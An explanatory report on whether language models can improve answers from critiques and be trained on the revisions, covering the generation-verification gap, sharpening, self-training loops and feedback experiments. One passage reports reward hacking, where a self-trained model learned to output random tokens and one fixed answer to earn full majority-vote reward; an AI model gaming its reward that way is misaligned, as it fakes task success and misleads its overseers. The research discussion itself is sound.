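# Can a language model improve its own answers from feedback, and can it then be trained on the result?

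## Why a model may succeed only after it has read a critique

A large language model often writes a better answer after a user points out what is wrong with its first one. Since about 2022, researchers have trained models on these second answers, hoping that the models will then write the better version on the first try.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which introduces SDPO, a method that trains a model to match its own predictions made with feedback in view. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answered with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." They then added that feedback to the prompt and recomputed how probable the model found each piece of its original answer. Most pieces kept roughly the same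 probability. The change was at the end of the range, where the model now favoured code that stops short of n, even though nobody had shown it the corrected line.

The model used the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to any input, in both readings. If those weights could produce the right code, why did they produce the wrong code first? Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* that a model aware of a flaw should, logically, not have produced the flawed answer.

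The reason a critique helps affects what training on the revisions has to do. If the model already had the ability to give the better answer, training only has to get the model to use it without a critique. If the critique supplied something the model lacked, training has to teach the model something new, and whoever wrote the critique deserves at least part of the credit for the better answer.

### Sampling, conditioning and fine-tuning

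A language model does not store one answer per prompt. It writes in tokens, pieces of text about a word long or shorter, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This is sampling. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

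where $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ everything written before it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, accordingly define a model (a "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) as a map from prompts to distributions over outputs.

This already makes the logical point that Luo and colleagues raise less puzzling, as one of their own examples shows. A school maths question asks for the price of one razor when a shopper takes two packs of four, at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. PaLM-2-L, a Google model of the time, included the price of both packs and answered 75 cents. When prompted to look for flaws in that answer, the same model found that the second pack was free and arrived at 25 cents. Even before any critique, though, the model was almost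 as likely to give the correct answer as the most common wrong one. When the researchers sampled many answers to the question, the correct one turned up 0.93 times as often. The logical objection would fit a model that held a single opinion about the answer, but it fits much less well when the answer is one sample from a distribution.

A language model's output distribution is conditioned on its prompt, so adding text to the prompt changes the distribution. To get a revision, we build a longer prompt $x'$ from the original prompt $x$, the first attempt and the critique, and sample from $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$ instead of $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$. The same model can give a better answer because its input has changed, but this does not explain what the added text did.

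Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights to make chosen texts more probable. When researchers fine-tune on revisions, they raise $\pi(\text{revision} \mid x)$, the probability that the model produces the revision from the original prompt $x$ alone, without the critique. Song and colleagues say that this "compiles away" the need for feedback.

### Critic, reviser and tuned model

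This section distinguishes between the critic, the reviser and the tuned model. The critic writes the critique, and may be a person, a program that reports errors, another model, or the model that made the first attempt. The reviser reads the prompt, the attempt and usually the critique, then writes a new answer. The tuned model is the one whose weights change during training.

Earlier surveys made similar distinctions. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, compared the language model to a patient, the critic to a doctor and the "refine model" to the treatment. Their treatment includes repairing either the text or the model, and treating these as the same is risky because training on an excellent revision may not improve the model at all. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, separate the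 initial response, the feedback and the refinement, and point out that an experiment using different models for these steps cannot show that a model can improve its own answers.

When a model improves after reading a critique, part of the improvement comes from the critic, and that part can be large. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) had several critics look for errors in wrong solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The critics could see a reference solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 57 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B, criticising its own work with the same reference solution, did so in 18 to 21 per cent.

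"The same model" can also mean different things. In the range example it means identical weights, since one network wrote the answer and then rescored it. It can also mean an earlier copy. During training, Hübotter and colleagues got stable results when the model that received the feedback had its weights frozen at their starting values or updated as a slow average of the current ones, but training against the current weights eventually diverged. It can even mean a related model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called imitation learning from language feedback. People wrote the critiques, and FeedME, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3, wrote both the drafts and the revisions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 itself because OpenAI's interface did not allow them to fine-tune FeedME. In such a setup, part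 of what a model learns may simply be the related model's writing style.

A model may succeed after reading a critique for any of four reasons, and several may apply in one case. The reasons differ in how the first attempt failed. A capability error persists because the model lacks the knowledge or skill the task needs. The model makes a stylistic error when it can already write a better answer but gets the form or emphasis wrong or doesn't follow instructions.

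### The critique reveals a preference that the prompt left open

The range function is not clearly wrong, since most people would take "from 1 to n" to include n. From the feedback "Don't include n", the model learns what this particular user wants, which it could not have worked out however skilled it was at programming.

Some published gains have come from feedback that revealed a requirement the first prompt had left out or left unclear. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined an earlier experiment in which a model had to write a text using a list of concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all the concepts, but the feedback step asked which ones were missing, and the score went up. Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt and compared again. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison "unfair"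 when the first attempt did not get the best available prompt or tools. They raise this issue for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, because the first prompt had not asked for harmless ones. The method may still be a sensible way to make replies harmless, but it isn't evidence that the model discovered a mistake.

"Stylistic error" is the more accurate of the two labels, but it is too coarse, because the answer was wrong only relative to a preference nobody had stated. Training on the revisions should make that preference the model's default. This is useful when nearly everyone shares the preference but harmful when only one user has it, because a model that has learned to leave out n will also leave it out for the next person who wants it.

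### The good answer was available but improbable

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a good answer 2 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct, written pass@k, is $1 - (1 - 0.02)^k$, which is about 15 per cent for eight samples and 87 per cent for a hundred. If a critique raises the 2 per cent to 60, it may have narrowed the model's answers to a range it could already reach, without teaching it any new skill. The razor question is a mild version of this, because the good answer was almost as likely as the bad one from the start.

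Under the definitions above, this is a stylistic error, even in mathematics, where "stylistic" sounds odd. Such errors are also the easiest to fix by training on revisions. The training should raise the success rate of a single sample towards what repeated sampling already achieved, and leave the success rate over very many samples roughly unchanged.

A model gives almost any string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so whether an answer counts as "available" depends on how many tries the model gets. An answer that turns up once in a million samples is, for most purposes, unavailable.

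### A second pass is easier than the first

Checking a finished Sudoku is much faster than solving one. If language models are similar, a model could recognise a bad answer even when it fails to write a good one. Kamoi and colleagues identify this idea, that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, as the hypothesis behind much work on self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without any outside information. A weaker version doesn't require the model to have any skill at checking. Revision could help because the second pass gives the model more tokens in which to compute and a draft to work from.

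Scheurer and colleagues found something that fits the weaker version. They told FeedME to improve its summaries without giving it any feedback, and human judges preferred the result to the original 59.4 per cent of the time. With human feedback in the prompt the figure was 63.9 per cent. So much of the gain came from having another go. (An instruction to improve a summary may also convey a preference that the first prompt did not, so the result does not isolate the extra computation.)

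For reasoning tasks, the claim that checking is easier looks doubtful. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) report that language models cannot find reasoning errors but can correct them when given their location. This suggests that finding an error is harder than correcting it, so a critique that locates the error gives the model substantial help.

When a model succeeds only after reading a critique, its first failure is neither a wholly missing skill nor just a matter of style, because the model can reach the answer but not in one pass. After training on revisions, the tuned model must do in one pass what took two. That could work if a shorter route to the answer exists, or if the model learns to check itself while writing, as models that reason at length before answering already do to some extent. Maniparambil and colleagues saw a trace of such checking when they put a critique in a model's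 context and rescored its wrong solutions to logic puzzles. Words such as "Wait" or "But" became the model's top choice at 23.9 per cent of the tokens they inspected just after an error, against 7.7 per cent after sound sentences. If training on revisions produces neither a shortcut nor a habit of checking, the tuned model will probably copy the look of a corrected answer without the reasoning that produced it.

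### The critique supplies knowledge or a step that the model lacked

A critique can also supply something the model did not have in any usable form, such as a program's output, a fact from a search engine, or the key lemma in a proof. In that case, the first failure was simply a capability error.

Maniparambil and colleagues looked for cases where a model succeeds only after reading a critique. They took 55 wrong solutions by Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, to 39 hard maths problems, 19 of which the model had failed to solve in eight attempts. The model critiqued each solution while able to see the reference solution. The researchers then cut the solution off at the first sentence the model had flagged, inserted the critique, and let the model continue. On the 19 unsolved problems, 9.3 per cent of continuations succeeded, compared with 4.3 per cent in a control that cut solutions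 at a fixed depth and inserted only a cue to correct the reasoning. They note that this measures help from a critic who has seen the reference solution, not unaided self-correction.

The doubling is good evidence that such a critique contains something useful, but weaker evidence that the model lacked it before. The control's 4.3 per cent shows that the model could already solve at least some of the "unsolved" problems, and a problem it has a 2 per cent chance of solving on each attempt will remain unsolved after eight attempts about 85 per cent of the time. The control also resumed from a different point in the solution, which may explain some of the gain.

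When a critique supplies a fact or step the model lacked, training on the revisions passes that information from the critic to the model. The model should then improve on prompts that need the same fact or step, but not much on others. The chance that at least one of very many samples is correct should also rise, unlike in the case where the model could already produce the right answer but rarely did. If the critique gave away the solution, though, the model may have learned only the solution to that one problem.

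### How much the help gives away

A single success after a critique rarely shows which explanation is correct. It helps to ask how much of the solution the critique supplied. The ordering below was made for this report and isn't a standard scale, although Song and colleagues list similar functions of feedback: it can locate an error, name a violated constraint or suggest a fix.

| Kind of help | What it might be for the range function | What the reviser must still work out |
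|---|---|---|
| "Try again" | "That is not what I wanted. Try again." | The fault, its place and the repair |
| A general criterion | "Check that the list starts and stops where it should." | Which end is at fault, and the repair |
| The place of the error | "Look at the second number in the range." | What is wrong with it, and the repair |
| A description of the fix | "Don't include n." | How to write it in Python |
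| The answer | `list(range(1, n))` | Nothing |

If a model succeeds with the weaker kinds of help near the top of the table, it suggests that the model already had the ability. Success that comes only with the stronger help at the bottom is little evidence of that, but we can't tell that a model needed the stronger help unless the weaker kinds were tried first and failed. For example, the critique "Don't include n" reveals much of the answer, but Qwen3-8B could surely write the shorter range without it if a prompt asked for one.

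Even minimal feedback gives a model some information. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes *SD-Zero*, a method in which one model writes an answer and then revises it knowing only whether the answer was right. That feedback is one bit of information from outside the model. A "try again" that appears only after failures provides the same bit.

Help that reveals more does not always include what less revealing help provides. A model given the correct answer may still not know where its draft went wrong. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models fail to locate the error in a wrong solution even when they are shown the correct one. This seems to matter for training as well. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to match the predictions it made when given extra context, and compared two kinds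 of context. Critiques that followed the model's own steps led to average accuracy 5.27 percentage points higher than reference solutions did, even though reference solutions reveal more. Their explanation is that a reference solution is worded differently throughout, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right, while a critique tied to those steps pushes it to change only the steps where the reasoning failed.

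## Theory and measurement: recognising a good answer against producing one

Most of the explanations above depend on how well a language model can recognise a better answer than the one it gave. Researchers usually measure this by having the model write many answers to the same prompt and judge each one, without revising any of them. If the answers it approves are better on average than all the answers it wrote, its judgement contains some information that its writing did not use.

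### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a definition that later work on self-training has taken up. (This is a different Song from the one behind the text-feedback paper in the previous section.) Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers and $g$ the model that judges them. $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers, which in mathematics is simply the fraction that are right. The judge scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight $w_g$. Multiply the probability of each answer by its weight, rescale so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one, and the result is a new distribution, $f[w_g]$. The generation-verification gap is the difference in quality:

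$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap is the improvement the model would get from following its own judgement. The simplest rule is a filter, which gives accepted answers a weight of one and rejected answers zero.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gets a certain question right in 40 per cent of its attempts. When it judges those attempts, it accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it keeps 32 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 32 of the 50 accepted answers, or 64 per cent, are right. The gap is 24 percentage points. With $p$ for the share of right answers, $a$ for the acceptance rate of right answers and $b$ for that of wrong ones, the general formula is

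$$\text{gap} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The gap is zero when $a = b$. A model that approves 80 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong, gains nothing from filtering them, and a model that approves wrong answers more often than right ones makes its results worse. The gap is also zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, because the answers are then all wrong or all right. Song and colleagues call the need to tell right answers from wrong ones "informative verification" and the need for a mix of both "improvable generation". For training, they also require the tuned model to reproduce the filtered distribution, and any shortfall reduces the gain.

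The 40 per cent has to be a success rate on a single question. Suppose instead the model always gets 40 questions out of 100 right and always fails the other 60. A filter with the same acceptance rates would still leave a set of answers that is 64 per cent right, because it rejects most of the answers to the questions the model fails. But no question has both a right and a wrong answer in the set, so training on it teaches the model nothing about the 60 questions it fails. The definition avoids this problem by rescaling the weights separately for each prompt.

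### Sharpening, and what a closed loop cannot add

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (December 2024), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues call the effect of such training "sharpening". Training moves probability onto the answers the model already rates highly and away from the rest. In their theory, an answer's rating is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

We can see the effect by putting that rating into a formula from *Mind the Gap*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high score, usually includes a penalty for drifting from the current model. The update then weights each answer by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the score is the logarithm of the answer's own probability, the new distribution is

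$$f_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log f(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = f(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares each probability and rescales. Three answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. After a few more rounds, the top answer has nearly all of the probability, whether or not it is right.

According to Song and colleagues' summary of the main theorem, fine-tuning on selected samples is optimal for this purpose under certain coverage conditions. Roughly, coverage means that the starting model already gives the highly rated answer enough probability for sampling to find it. To conclude that sharpening makes a model more accurate, we also have to assume that the answers it rates highly tend to be right. That assumption can't be proved mathematically, so we have to test it by measurement.

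A loop of this kind gets no information from outside the model. The model cannot learn from reweighting its own answers that the user in the earlier range example wants n left out, or learn a fact that was missing from its training data. The loop can still add computation. For example, checking a finished Sudoku grid takes work beyond filling it in, and training can store the results of that work in the weights. Song and colleagues also think that training a model on its good answers to easy problems could conceivably improve it on harder problems that need similar skills. In their own experiments, however, the only gains beyond the filtered distribution came from formatting.

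### How large the gap is

The measurements in *Mind the Gap* date from late 2024 and cover models that are now several generations old, so the numbers below may not hold for current models. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and one verdict on each answer. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions.

The researchers tried several ways of getting a verdict on an answer. The multiple-choice method compared the probability of the word "Correct" with that of "Incorrect". Another method asked for a short justification followed by a verdict or a score out of ten. They also ran knockout tournaments between pairs of answers.

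The table gives results for one model family, Qwen-2, on school maths problems (GSM8K), small Sudoku puzzles and trivia questions (Natural Questions). The maths and Sudoku figures use written verdicts, and the trivia figures use multiple choice. Accuracies are percentages and gaps are percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Maths: accuracy | Maths: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap |
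|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 17.0 | 41.5 | 0.3 |

The gains in maths are real but small, and they depend a lot on how the researchers asked for the verdict. For Qwen-1.5 14B, an older model, one multiple-choice filter lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while written yes-or-no verdicts raised it by 1.8. The methods agreed only weakly, and keeping only answers that passed three different checks raised the gap of the largest Qwen-2 model to 3.7 points. Treating "the model's judgement" as one thing is therefore a simplification, because a different way of asking can bring out information that the first way missed.

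Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, yet every Qwen-2 model except the largest gained essentially nothing from checking its own grids. The largest improved from about 9 per cent correct to about 26 per cent. A problem can therefore be easy to check in principle while a particular model is unable to check it. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw plenty of maths checking during pre-training but hardly any Sudoku checking. That explanation seems plausible to me for the smaller models, though they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

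*Mind the Gap* divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement, since an absolute gap is hard to compare across models when one that is already 99 per cent accurate can gain at most one point. In the invented example, a gain of 24 points out of a possible 60 is a relative gap of 40 per cent. The paper's main finding is that, with certain ways of judging, the relative gap rises steadily with the amount of computation spent on pre-training. For the Qwen-1.5 family with written scores, it rises from about zero in the smallest model to 15 per cent in the largest.

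The trend has exceptions. In the same Qwen-1.5 series, the 7-billion-parameter model has a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion one. Song and colleagues also state that small models cannot improve themselves, citing Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, but most of the gaps they measured for those two models are above zero. It would be fairer to call these gaps small and unreliable. The figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the filter thresholds that worked best, which requires knowing the right answers. The trend also did not appear in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. One possible reason is that developers have already trained some tuned models on the models' own filtered answers, which would reduce the gap. This exception matters because people mostly use tuned models.

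Song and colleagues also tested pairs of models, with one writing the answers and the other judging them. The gap grew when they replaced only the judge with a more capable model and shrank when they replaced only the writer with one, presumably because a more capable writer's mistakes were harder to spot.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

The trivia gaps in the table are close to zero at every size. Song and colleagues had predicted this because answering a trivia question depends on whether the model learned the fact in training, and looking at its own answer again adds no information.

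Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. At each stage of training, they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. Recognition consistently came first, and for a period a model could judge a fact well above chance while almost never producing it. With more exposure, the two abilities usually converged, although in one small model, Phi-4 Mini, they never fully did. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

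They found a similar pattern in commercial models. When they asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50 per cent of the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. (These figures are not on the same scale, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores.)

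If those acceptance rates also held for the model's own answers, the formula above, with $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.12$, would give an accuracy of 87 per cent after filtering, a gap of 37 points. Song and colleagues found almost no gap. The models and the ways of judging differ, but I think two other differences matter more. First, the false scores came from Davidson and colleagues, and a model should reject these more easily than wrong scores that it produced itself because it gave them a high probability. Second, the 50 per cent is an average over many games. If the model always gives the correct score for some games and never gives it for the others, filtering can't improve the answer to any single question. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection among a model's own samples, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

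Both findings can therefore be true. A model may recognise a fact when given it but be unable to produce it. When a model adopts a correct fact from a critique, it may recognise the fact rather than merely defer to the critique, but its agreement is poor evidence that it could have found the fact alone. Training on such revisions might still work well, because repeated exposure turned recognition into recall in these experiments.

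Models also make mistakes in recognising answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated version of an invented fact, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. Commercial models had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall or overall recognition. For facts, then, a lack of computation does not seem to be the main problem, and a second pass alone should not help much.

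### Why the gains stop after a few rounds

If a model keeps accepting 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, each round of filtering and training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 8/3. Accuracy that starts at 40 per cent then rises to 64, 83 and 93 per cent over three rounds, and approaches 100 per cent with further rounds.

Real loops stall well before that. Song and colleagues ran this procedure on school maths problems with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all model sizes. On harder competition problems, this took about four rounds.

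The calculation wrongly assumes that the acceptance rates stay the same. The 18 wrong answers that passed the first filter had some feature that led this model to accept them, and it will probably accept them again. In the extreme case where the model always gives the same verdict on a given answer, the second round accepts everything that survived the first, and accuracy stays at 64 per cent. A closed loop therefore removes only the mistakes that the model can detect.

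Song and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model converges on wrong answers to some questions. Over successive rounds, their models became more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. This narrowing disappeared when the researchers filtered with the true answers instead. It returned when they used a much larger model as the judge, because that model also approved some wrong answers. The narrowing therefore seems to come from errors in judging rather than from training on selected answers in itself.

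After the first round of the experiment, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than their filtered training data. These scores overstated the models' improvement in mathematics, because they had also learned to put the final answer where the scoring program looked for it.

### When a model trains on its own agreement

A model can also get a training signal without judging its answers. It answers the same question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the limits of this method with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that reached the most common answer received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0, with no check against the true answer. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions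 more likely, and the updated model repeated the process.

At first it worked very well. The model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the best results of a copy trained on the true answers. With DAPO, the largest and hardest set, it got to about 75 per cent of what the copy eventually reached.

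On DAPO, accuracy peaked after some 400 to 600 training steps and then declined, while the reward suddenly rose. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Because the reward measures agreement between the model's own answers, the model could earn full reward by giving one fixed answer to everything instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking.

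Agreement among a model's answers is a weaker signal than a verdict on them, because it ignores their content. If 40 per cent of the attempts at a question are right and the wrong ones are scattered, a vote picks the right answer, but if 45 per cent share the same mistake, it picks the mistake and training reinforces it. In the razor question from the previous section, the right answer was slightly less common than the most common wrong one. With enough samples, the vote would pick the wrong answer and training on it would displace the right one, even though the same model found the right answer when prompted to look for flaws.

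Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies for collapse. They could stop training near the peak by tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO was enough, but this method reintroduces outside information. They also took the majority answers once, from the original model, and held them fixed during training. The model then could not raise its reward by changing what counted as correct, and it did about as well as before without collapsing. Finally, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they identified without true answers by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed most often. Collapse then came much later, if at all.

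The fixed-answer result suggests that most of the benefit came from information the model had before training, which fits the idea of sharpening. But these results all come from one model that already knew a lot of mathematics, and a model that knew less might not show the same early gains.

### Recognising a flaw and naming it

To write a useful critique, a model must put an answer's flaw into words, which takes more than preferring one answer to another. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) measured the difference between these two abilities. The models are long obsolete and the results are dated, but the design is still worth knowing because it puts writing, judging and criticising on one scale.

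They fine-tuned five models of different capability on human examples. Each model learned to summarise some aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had a flaw, write a critique of it, and judge whether a critique was valid. Because each model learned all four tasks, a difference between its judging and its criticising could not result from using a more knowledgeable model as the critic.

To compute each score, the researchers choose one of two summaries that a model has written of the same text. For the generator score, they choose at random. For the discriminator score, they choose the one the model considers less likely to be flawed. For the critique score, the model criticises both summaries, a person decides which critique points out the more serious genuine flaw, and the researchers choose the other summary. People then compare the chosen summary with an ordinary one. A random choice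 wins 50 per cent of the time and a perfect choice wins 75 per cent, apart from ties.

Both kinds of selection beat a random choice, except on tasks the models could not do at all. For summaries, the discriminator did better than the critiques, by about the same margin at every level of capability. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not express in critiques.

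That reading is reasonable, but they also mention that the discriminator may have learned to recognise the writing style of particular human contributors and to mark down those whose summaries tended to attract criticism. It would then pick the better summary quite often without detecting any flaw. The human judgements used as ground truth were also imperfect. In a related experiment on longer passages, people working alone found something to criticise in 54 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 78 per cent when they had the model's critiques to help them.

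The researchers repeated the comparison on artificial tasks where a program could check everything. The discriminator again beat the critiques in a logic task that required choosing true or false for each of several variables. The critiques did better in six-digit addition, reading comprehension and, according to the appendix, putting words in alphabetical order. This seems strange at first, because it means the model was better at naming an error than at telling whether there was one.

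Saunders and colleagues suspect that the critic's advantage over the discriminator came from the scoring. In the addition task, a critique has to name a wrong digit and give its correct value, and a program checks the claim against the truth. Suppose a critic claims to find an error in every sum, and its claim is correct for about 30 per cent of the wrong sums. The program throws out its criticisms of right answers, so these false alarms don't lower its score. Given one right and one wrong answer, the critic identifies the wrong one 30 per cent of the time and the choice is random otherwise, so it is correct in about 65 per cent of cases. The program doesn't filter out the discriminator's mistakes in this way. A fairer test would have the model judge its own critiques too, but the researchers did not run that test on these tasks. They also note that writing out a critique might help a model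 reason, which would be a real advantage.

I think the suspicion is probably right, and it applies to much more than addition. Whenever a person or a program discards the bad critiques, some of the improvement in the revision comes from that filtering.

In the same study, the larger models could also improve their own summaries by revising them, but the smallest could not. Revisions based on a critique beat revisions without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Picking the best of eight revisions made without a critique may have done better still. For these models, repeated attempts and selection seem to have mattered at least as much as the content of the critiques.

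### Would a model that knew about a flaw have avoided it?

Saunders and colleagues also consider the previous section's objection that a model aware of a flaw should not have produced it, and they answer that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid. The measurements allow a direct test of the objection. If it held in general, the generation-verification gap would be zero on every task.

In *Mind the Gap*, the largest Qwen-2 model nearly tripled its accuracy on Sudoku by discarding grids that it judged to be wrong. The objection that a model cannot gain from judging its own answers is therefore wrong as a claim about logic, but it is a much better rough description of how the models in the paper behaved. On trivia, they gained almost nothing. On school maths, 18 per cent of the largest Qwen-2 model's answers were wrong, and filtering by its own written verdicts reduced this only to about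 16 per cent.

The phrase "knew about a flaw" is part of the problem, because a model judges an answer after reading all of it but had to choose each token before the rest existed. A model could reliably notice that the last row of a grid repeats a number and still have had no sign of a problem when it filled in the first row. And a model that marks down a summary for its style has not found a flaw it could have avoided.

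The objection becomes more convincing after self-training. Once a model has trained on its own verdicts until the gap closes, it largely does avoid the flaws it can recognise, and most of its remaining mistakes are ones it wrongly judges to be acceptable. If the model still improves after reading a critique, the critique most likely brought in outside information or got the model to check the answer in a way the training had not used.

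## Experiments where the model revises from outside feedback

To revise an answer, a model has to find what is wrong with it and then write something better. Outside feedback can identify the fault and sometimes supply part of the fix. If revisions improve a lot once someone points out the fault, the model's main problem was finding it. The model probably cannot fix the fault if its revisions stay poor even when the feedback describes the fault in full. Several studies have therefore varied how much the feedback reveals and recorded how often the revisions succeed.

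### From "wrong" to "here is the fix"

The most direct comparison comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They used two revisers, the small Qwen3-8B and Google's much more capable Gemini-3-Flash. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, maths and logic. Gemini-3-Flash then wrote four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with a different kind of mistake: swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users.

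Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the feedback, in the style of a hurried user. The shortest version said only that the answer was wrong. A fuller version described the problem, and the fullest said how to fix it. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, checked whether each revision had repaired the planted mistake.

Qwen3-8B repaired 49.2 per cent of the mistakes when asked to improve the answer without any feedback. It repaired 59.5 per cent when told only that the answer was wrong, 65.9 per cent when given a description of the problem, and 80.8 per cent when told how to fix it. (These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 42.7 per cent without feedback and 77.9 per cent with the fullest feedback.) About a third of the gain came from telling the model that the answer was wrong, and nearly half came from adding the fix. These shares are approximate because the researchers tested the two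 weaker kinds of feedback on only 400 answers each.

Gemini-3-Flash had less room to improve, since it repaired 86.3 per cent of the mistakes without feedback. With the fullest feedback, it repaired 95.6 per cent. Telling it only that an answer was wrong added about 3 percentage points, and describing the problem added between 6 and 9, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

Planted mistakes are probably easier to repair than a model's own, because they may clash with the usually sound text around them and don't come from anything the reviser misunderstood. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that a model judged would apply to anyone asking the same question. Gemini-3-Flash resolved 89 per cent of the issues when it saw the complaint and 70 per cent when it did not. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 26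 per cent.

The results from real conversations deserve less weight. The automatic verdicts agreed with those of human annotators much less on real complaints (Cohen's kappa of 0.24) than on planted mistakes (0.81). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The comparison also favours the reviser that saw the complaint, because a revision counted as successful if it dealt with that complaint, and the other reviser had to guess what the user disliked.

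### Telling a model where its mistake is

A critique usually reveals both where a problem is and something about how to fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* separated the two by telling the model only where a mistake was. The researchers had PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, solve five kinds of puzzle in numbered steps. For four kinds, people with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution and agreed almost perfectly with each other. A program marked the mistakes in the fifth.

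The researchers then asked five models to name the step containing the first mistake, or to say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 per cent correct overall. To test repair, they cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the first mistake and, without providing a critique, had the same model write that step again, up to eight times, until it produced something different. The model then continued to the end. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step.

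The table gives PaLM 2's results in percentages. The first column of figures shows its accuracy at finding the first mistake, using whichever of three prompts worked best for each puzzle. The other two columns show how many wrong answers became right.

| Puzzle | Finds the first mistake | Repaired from the true location | Repaired from a random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 16.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
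| Tracking shuffled objects | 55.7 | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 38.0 | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 23.7 | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Matching brackets | 17.9 | 18.1 | 5.2 |

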